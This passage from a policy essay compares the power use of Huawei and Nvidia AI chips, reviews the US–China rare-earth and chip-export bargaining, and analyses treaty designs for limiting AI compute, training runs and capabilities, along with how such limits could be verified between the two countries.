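If Chinese chips use more power than American ones for the same work, a country with plenty of electricity can supply the extra power. Horinger and Colossus 2 give a rough idea of how much electricity that would take.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Main chips | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | Nvidia B200 and B300 |
| Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
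| Power for computing equipment | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Power per H100-equivalent | 2.10 kW | 0.85 kW |

Horinger needs about two and a half times as much power as Colossus 2 for each unit of computing capacity. To match Colossus 2 with Horinger's mix of Huawei chips, China would need about 2,330 megawatts (1,112,000 × 2.10 kW). That is about 1,390 megawatts more than Colossus 2 uses for its computing equipment.

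Cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50 per cent to a site's power needs, and data centres on average use 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity, according to Epoch AI. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, the extra electricity would therefore be:

- at least 1,390 MW × 1.2 × 0.6 × 8,760 hours, or about 9 TWh
- at most 1,390 MW × 1.5 × 0.8 × 8,760 hours, or about 15 TWh

The extra electricity needed to run less efficient chips at a site as large as Colossus 2 would equal 2 to 3 per cent of the growth in China's electricity demand in 2025, which was 503 TWh. That is a small amount for a country expanding its power supply so quickly, although China may not have that much power to spare, since other users took up the growth in 2025.

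A comparison of two smaller systems gives nearly the same ratio. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares a Huawei system of 384 chips with an Nvidia system of 72. The Huawei system could do about 300 quadrillion calculations a second, against 180 quadrillion for Nvidia's, but it drew 4.1 times as much power, so it used about two and a half times as much energy per calculation. *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, from Tom's Hardware, puts the ratio at 2.3, based on a power draw of 559 kilowatts for Huawei's system and 145 for Nvidia's.

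The real power penalty is probably larger, because all these figures use peak speeds and Huawei's less mature software leaves more of that speed unused. The penalty may also grow, since Nvidia claims its next generation of chips, Rubin, does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the current one. If so, today's Huawei chips would need about 13 times as much power as Rubin for the same output.

Huawei's next chips may not help much. Epoch AI expects a sixth building at Horinger to open in 2028 with the newer Ascend 950DT, adding about 37,000 H100-equivalents for 135 megawatts. That is 3.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, more than the chips there now use. But this is only a projection, and Huawei had not specified the chip's power use when TechRadar's *Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD vs Nvidia DGX SuperPOD vs AMD Instinct Mega POD* compared it with its rivals.

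### The chips Huawei can't make

The calculation so far assumes that China has enough chips. Matching Colossus 2 would require Huawei chips equivalent to 1.1 million H100s, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make only 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. At that rate, Huawei would need about fifteen months to produce as much computing capacity as this single American site holds.

Nvidia's output for 2026 is about 23 million H100-equivalents. Running that much capacity on chips as inefficient as Horinger's would take roughly 300 to 510 TWh a year, or 3 to 5 per cent of China's electricity demand. China could plausibly add that much supply in a few years, but Huawei would need 26 years to make the chips at its 2026 rate. Patel and his colleagues also wrote in 2025 that China was short of chips, not power.

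The scarcest part is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough that it doesn't sit idle. Of the 1.5 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, only about 240,000 will have Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, and the remaining 510,000 will depend on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled in. The stockpile should run out during 2026. If Huawei then relied on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

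China's manufacturing strength can help, but slowly. In an optimistic case, where Chinese factories increase HBM production eighteenfold by the end of 2030, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. That would be a large increase, but Huawei's output would still be less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

Manufacturing also helps Huawei make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Huawei's 384-chip system needs 6,912 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light, and China is good at making networking equipment. Huawei plans to ship systems of 8,192 chips at the end of 2026 and of 15,488 a year later. But distant chips in large systems must share connections, so they may spend much of their time waiting for data. Building larger systems also doesn't relieve the chip shortage.

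Talented engineers can get more out of the hardware. Chinese laboratories have already used far less computing power to build models that come close to American ones, and the chip shortage gives them a strong reason to keep improving efficiency. But DeepSeek could not complete a single training run of its R2 model on Huawei's chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. It reportedly trained a later model, V4, on Huawei's chips, which suggests that engineers can solve such problems with time. Better software raises the output of each chip, though, and American companies can adopt many of the same improvements.

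China's energy strength does little to offset its shortage of chips, but it could quickly matter much more if Washington relaxed its export controls or the American grid fell behind. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, three million of Nvidia's H200s would provide more computing power than China's own yearly chip production until 2028 or 2029. China could probably power them more easily than an American company could. Edelman thinks a lack of power for American companies' chips could become a serious problem over the next five to ten years.

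### Rare earths for chips

Rare earths are a group of metals used in powerful magnets for cars, missiles, drones and many other products. China mines about 60 per cent of the rare earths used in magnets and refines about 90 per cent. Unlike spare electricity, rare earths are something China can deny to the United States.

In April 2025 China responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring licences to export several rare earths, and factories abroad soon ran short of magnets. The same month, the United States stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with earlier export rules. Washington allowed the sales again in July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said this was part of a deal on magnets, which makes the decision the clearest case of trading chips for rare earths.

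That arrangement did not last. In September the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. In October China announced much broader rare-earth controls, including case-by-case reviews of exports for making advanced chips or for AI with military uses. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed on a truce:

| China agreed to | The United States agreed to |
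|---|---|
| suspend the October rare-earth controls for a year | suspend the new blacklist rule for a year |
| license more exports of rare earths and other minerals | cut its fentanyl-related tariff from 20 to 10 per cent |
| buy American soybeans | suspend new port fees on Chinese ships |

Advanced chips were not part of the truce. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had not discussed Blackwell, Nvidia's best generation of chips at the time. In December he decided separately to let Nvidia sell China the H200 in return for a 25 per cent share of the revenue.

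China then made little use of the concession. According to Tom's Hardware, the conditions of sale required Chinese customers to use their H200s inside China, while Beijing told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only abroad. Taken literally, the two rules left Chinese companies with nowhere to use the chips. Beijing prefers to build its own chip industry, so American chips give Washington less bargaining power than their technical lead suggests.

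On 23 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two governments had extended their trade truce by two months, to 10 January 2027, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). He said China was buying the 25 million tonnes of soybeans it had promised but was falling short on other farm products. China had suspended its broadest controls on rare-earth exports, but American buyers had not got their old supply back. After the leaders' summit in Washington that week, the White House said the two sides were still working to return rare-earth shipments to "appropriate levels", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

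China confirmed its side of the extension on 9 November, according to Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen ten days later, the same day the American rule took effect against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through foreign data centres. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reported no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts counted the new chip restrictions among the main threats to the truce.

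None of these bargains limited AI development. Both governments agreed to hold back some export controls, but neither accepted a ceiling on chips, training or models. The H20 and H200 decisions would, if anything, have allowed more AI development in China.

The truce shows that a country well behind in AI can still have enough leverage to make the leader bargain. So far China has used that leverage to get relief from tariffs and export restrictions. There is no public sign that it has asked for limits on American AI in return for rare earths, and nobody knows how Washington would respond if it did.

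China might not have the leverage for long. The United States and its allies are paying for new mines and refineries, and China is paying for new chip factories. Each government can therefore use the truce to reduce its dependence on the other. Either might then have less reason to renew the truce.

### Could they balance each other in an agreement?

Using a strength to win a concession is easier than getting a rival to accept that strength as a permanent counterweight. There are several reasons to doubt that China's civilian strengths could balance an American lead in chips.

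Chips and the Chinese strengths that might offset them change at very different speeds. In 2026 Nvidia's best chip had nearly seven times the computing power of Huawei's, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to reach about 17 in 2027. Electricity supply grows by a few per cent a year, and a new mine or refinery can take most of a decade. A bargain that looked fair when signed could therefore look one-sided a year or two later. Even the American advantages that offset Soviet throw-weight in SALT I lasted only about five years.

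An advantage can balance another without being limited by a treaty. SALT I did not restrict American bombers, and Washington counted them when it judged the balance because the United States could keep them. The same could be true of China's strengths, most of which also serve the whole economy. China could not promise to hold down its electricity supply as the Soviet Union promised to stop building silos, because homes, steelworks and electric cars depend on it. Data centres used only about 2 per cent of the world's electricity in 2025, according to figures in Evans and Nam (2026), *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy*.

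Private ownership is a further complication. SpaceX's AI company owns the chips at Colossus 2, and Anthropic and the coding company Cursor also use them. Neither government can transfer researchers to the other side. Governments can still regulate what they do not own, and both have used export licences to control privately owned goods. It would be harder for either to promise that its companies would keep investing or that its best engineers would stay.

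Governments can agree on offsets without a common unit, although the lack of one is the most obvious objection here. Nobody can say how many gigawatts are worth a million H100s, or how many tonnes of refined metal equal a good research team. In SALT I, American and Soviet negotiators never agreed on how many warheads made up for a missile launcher, or even on why the ceilings were unequal. In the Busan truce, the United States and China traded concessions on soybeans, port fees and rare earths, again without a common unit. Each government only had to decide that it preferred the whole package to no deal.

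That reply deals with the problem of measurement, but the two cases also differ more deeply. Warheads, bombers and missile launchers all did the same job. A country with fewer launchers could still destroy its enemy with the warheads it had, so its advantage in warheads offset the danger from the other side's launchers. Electricity does not offset the danger from American AI in the same way, because if Chinese leaders fear that an American model will find flaws in their computer networks, more solar farms will not protect those networks.

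Factories and rare earths come closer to offsetting American chips. In a long war, a country that could build drones and ships quickly might make up for worse software, and a cut in rare-earth supplies could slow American weapons production. These strengths might make Beijing feel safe enough to accept a lower limit on AI. Washington would be more likely to see Chinese factories as another threat than as a reason to feel fairly treated, but it would only have to want the limit, not agree with Beijing's reasoning.

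Some evidence suggests that Beijing values the use of AI more than having the best model. JPMorganChase describes China as betting that wide adoption and the use of AI in physical systems will matter more than a lead at the frontier. Kyle Chan of Brookings calls Chinese policymakers "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they take AI very seriously but are not fixed on building a system that can do any mental task a human can. A government with those priorities might accept being behind in the most advanced models if it could keep putting good ones into its factories. But China is also spending heavily to replace Nvidia's chips, which suggests that it wants to keep the option of competing for the lead.

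## What limits could both a leader and a laggard accept?

China would lose the chance to catch up under a treaty that kept it behind for good, and the United States would lose its lead under one that let China catch up. But negotiators can choose what to limit, at what level and for how long, and some combinations require much smaller concessions from each side than others.

To compare the designs, suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the laggard has 15. These numbers are invented, and a unit is a fixed amount of processing capacity running for a year.

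| Design | Leader's maximum | Laggard's maximum | What inspectors must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 100 | 15 | all the compute in both countries |
| Equal ceiling of 120 | 120 | 120 | totals, once either side gets close |
| Equal ceiling of 50 | 50 | 50 | the leader's cuts, and later the laggard's growth |
| Fixed ratio of 5 to 2 | 100 | 40 | all the compute in both countries |
| Cap of 10 units per training run | no limit | no limit | what the chips are doing |
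| Ban on a dangerous capability | no limit | no limit | what the models can do |
| Sale of 10 units in return for inspection | no limit | no limit | the chips sold |

### Limits on total compute

A freeze keeps the ratio at 100 to 15, much as the 1964 proposal would have kept the missile ratio. The laggard gains from a freeze only if it expects to fall further behind without one. Suppose that without a freeze the leader would reach 400 units in two years and the laggard 45. The freeze would prevent 300 units of growth by the leader and 30 by the laggard, and it would hold the gap at 85 units instead of 355. A laggard that expected to reach 100 units in those two years would refuse.

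An equal ceiling of 120 units of compute lets the leader grow by a fifth, from 100, and the laggard eightfold, from 15. If the laggard doubled its compute every year, it would catch up in three years. High ceilings are easier to agree on because the leader loses its lead slowly and does not have to switch anything off. The Vladivostok accord of 1974 also set its equal limit near the level of the side that had more. But a right to 120 units is of little use to a laggard that cannot get the chips, so China would probably want looser export controls as well.

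A ceiling of 50 would require only the leader to cut, while letting the laggard more than triple its compute. American companies own most of the leader's chips and would want compensation for losing half of them. A leader might accept such terms if it saw the compute itself as dangerous, but would be unlikely to otherwise.

A fixed ratio of 5 to 2, like the naval ratios of 1922, would let the laggard grow to 40 units while the leader stayed at 100. The laggard would accept second place in return for a limit on how far behind it could fall. Negotiators could make second place easier to accept by letting the ratio move towards equality over time.

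### A cap on each training run

A cap of 10 units of compute per training run would limit both sides, because each has enough for a bigger run. The leader could still do ten such runs a year, while the laggard could do one and a half. The leader could try more ideas, keep the best result and serve more customers, but it could no longer use its extra chips to train a larger model.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on AI far more capable than humans, has drafted a treaty around a cap of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs. Runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents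 together outside a monitored site. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the banned level, so small unmonitored clusters would be of little use for cheating. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the same thresholds.

The draft gives the United States and China the same limits. Neither could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. They would also have equal vetoes on the council that ran the agreement, which the leader could grant without giving the laggard any chips. The Director-General of the agreement's technical body could change the thresholds in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it. Other countries would join without a veto, at least at first, so much of the inequality would be between the two countries and the rest.

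Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The United States would give up any future lead, but both countries could keep using their existing models, and the American ones are better. China would give up its chance to match them by training larger models.

A cap on training also loosens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. (The same progress would widen a frozen gap, since after a year 100 and 15 units could do what 300 and 45 do now.) Their draft therefore restricts research too, which inspectors would have to check by interviewing scientists and relying on whistleblowers. An earlier proposal, *Keep the Future Human* (2023), would instead let an international agency lower the limit to offset better algorithms.

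### A ban on dangerous capabilities

A ban on something neither country has, such as superintelligence, treats them equally from the start. The leader gives up the chance to get it first, and the laggard no longer has to fear that the leader will. If the leader already has the capability, it has to give up an advantage it holds. A laggard that is about to acquire the capability may also refuse a ban, as China refused the test ban a year before its first nuclear explosion.

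Inspectors would have to test models, and a government could keep its best one away from them. A ban on uses is even harder to check, because the same model can search software for flaws either to fix them or to exploit them.

*Before parity* describes a catch-up period for defenders, which is a temporary capability ban. It would give the laggard time to repair its software, and would bind the laggard only if it overtook the leader. Both sides would need to agree on a test for which models to hold back, and the leader would have to show that its own hackers were not using such a model in the meantime.

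The China Books Review essay's offer to test Chinese companies' software with Mythos is less generous than it looks. The proposal would cap the testers' use of the model and place fewer restrictions on institutions in allied countries. The Chinese companies would also have to show their code to American engineers, who would then know where its flaws were.

### Chips in exchange for inspection

So far Washington has sold access to chips for money. Four months before the H200 decision, it let Nvidia and AMD sell some AI chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, which Fortune (2025) described as turning export controls into "something like a bargaining chip". After the H200 decision, FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) reported that Beijing would limit sales of some of the approved chips and exclude them from its subsidy programmes.

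Inspection would be a more useful condition of sale than a share of the revenue. If a laggard had 15 units and the leader sold it 10 more on condition that inspectors could monitor them, the leader would know what 40 per cent of the laggard's units were doing. The laggard could keep its original 15 private. This would give both governments practice at checking a limit, although it would not be a limit itself.

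Data centres outside China would be a good place to start. Washington now requires licences for serving Chinese customers there. It could grant them in return for monitoring, which would not require inspectors to enter China.

### Sharing algorithms but not chips

Negotiators could also equalise one part of the gap and leave another. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, took this approach in July 2026 in "Plan A", a scenario for a "verified slowdown" (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026). In the group's *AI 2040*, the two governments delay superintelligence by about a decade. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, each government lets the other audit its data centres, and they raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same rate.

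The agreement would preserve an American lead in compute, but companies would have to publish their research, so China would catch up in algorithms. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, calls this "a serious concession to China" in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, and thinks it is partly why Beijing might sign.

The American lead in compute would shrink too. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* puts the American share of world compute at 80 per cent before the agreement and 35 per cent in 2040, while China's share rises from 8 to 20 per cent. As insurance, each country would build its new data centres where the other could destroy them. If the agreement collapsed and each destroyed the other's new data centres, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would return to 10 to 1.

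That insurance covers only the chips, because Chinese engineers would still know the algorithms. Forethought worries that China would therefore be much stronger if the deal collapsed than it is today. This appeals to China, because the United States could not take the concession back.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman thinks the terms that would attract Beijing are the ones most likely to repel Washington. Beijing would see an agreement that kept a decisive American lead as containment. Kokotajlo answers that negotiators can add and remove concessions until both sides are satisfied. That works only if both governments fear an uncontrolled race enough to give something up to avoid it. Many divisions of compute and algorithms may then be acceptable to both, but without that fear, no amount of monitoring will make any division acceptable.

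The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for having no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising but risky training method in 2031, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree to ban it. A weaker country has particular reason to want rules instead. MIRI's vetoes at least provide a rule for disagreements, since they leave the existing limits in place.

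Kokotajlo now thinks the United States might do better to start with rules for its own companies and then ask China to match them. One of his ideas is to limit research and training to 20 per cent of a company's compute, compared with perhaps half today. In the example, the leader's research compute would fall from 50 units to 20, which is still more than the laggard's total compute. He expects Chinese progress to slow as well, because so much of it comes from copying American work.

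### Who has more to lose from inspection?

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes compute as one of the most promising things to verify, because frontier models require it. Inspectors could start with simple methods. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), they could immediately visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed.

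Limits are harder to verify at undeclared sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites a single analysis showing that outsiders can detect a site with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and nobody has established how much smaller a site they could find. MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is more than 600 times lower, so enforcing it would take sales records, informants and surprise inspections.

China would find it especially hard to prove that it had declared everything, because so many of its chips were smuggled in. Kokotajlo points out that the Chinese government may not know where those chips are, so even if it meant to comply, it could fail to account for them, and Washington would suspect a secret project. Inspectors might also learn how Chinese companies get so much out of so few chips, which is one of their main strengths.

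Inspection could burden the leader more than the laggard, because the United States has more data centres to open and more valuable models to protect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a scenario in which an American company can automate almost all remote work and China threatens war. The two governments agree to slow American development, and most of the monitoring takes place in the United States. China might also receive older American models or a share of the economic gains. In this scenario, the United States accepts more inspection than China only because it fears a war.

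The size of the gap also affects how good inspection has to be. If the official totals were 100 and 15, a laggard that hid 5 units would still be far behind, but if both sides officially had 50, hiding 5 would put it ahead. So although parity may make limits easier to sign, it may also make them harder to enforce.

### Short terms and review dates

If limits have a fixed term, both sides know when they will end. A laggard under a short freeze can then build again, and a leader that has let its rival grow can respond. SALT I's five-year term may be too long for AI.

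*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which neither country develops more capable AI but both keep adding chips. The follower starts six months behind. If it secretly resumed development on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch the paused leader, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. The leader would have to discover the cheating within those 12 months.

If monitoring would expose a cheat m times a month on average, the chance of exposure within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). In Gan's example, each country values cooperation at 2.5, successful cheating at 3.2 and an open race, which follows if it is caught, at 1. Cheating does not pay if

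3.2e^(−mw) + 1 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

which means that m must be at least 0.383/w. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither will pay for an m above 0.056. The agreement therefore needs a window of at least 6.9 months.

As the follower adds chips, the time it would need to catch up falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. The agreement stops being worth its cost after about 19 months, even though the visible gap has not changed. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months, so at the same monitoring cost the agreement could not begin.

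The 19-month figure is not a forecast, because Gan chose the model's values for illustration and left out the danger of exposing secrets to inspectors. But if growing compute makes cheating faster, monitoring must improve every year to sustain a long pause. In the example, halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, and a verified promise by both countries to do the same safety research extends it to about 25 months. Either would still be much shorter than Plan A's five-year pause.

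Short terms would help here too. In Gan's model, a follower that cheated during a pause of less than 12 months could not catch up before the leader was free to resume. After a year of compliance, the next term would have to be shorter than 8.6 months to give the same protection. Short terms would reassure the leader but not the follower, because a leader that cheated would pull further ahead from the first day.

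Freezing the number of chips as well would stop the window from shrinking in this way. Forethought leans towards stopping hardware growth first and letting software improve slowly, because extra compute would make any later race much faster. But a hardware freeze at today's levels would keep China's large disadvantage in chips, so the safer agreement could be the one China likes least.

Review dates might ease that conflict. Friedman favours starting with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse. In the example, the two countries could freeze at 100 and 15 for a year, then let the laggard grow to 25 and later to 40 if inspectors found no violations. The leader would see evidence of compliance before each concession. The laggard would have to open its data centres first and trust the leader to keep its promise, so it would probably want some of the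 chips in advance.
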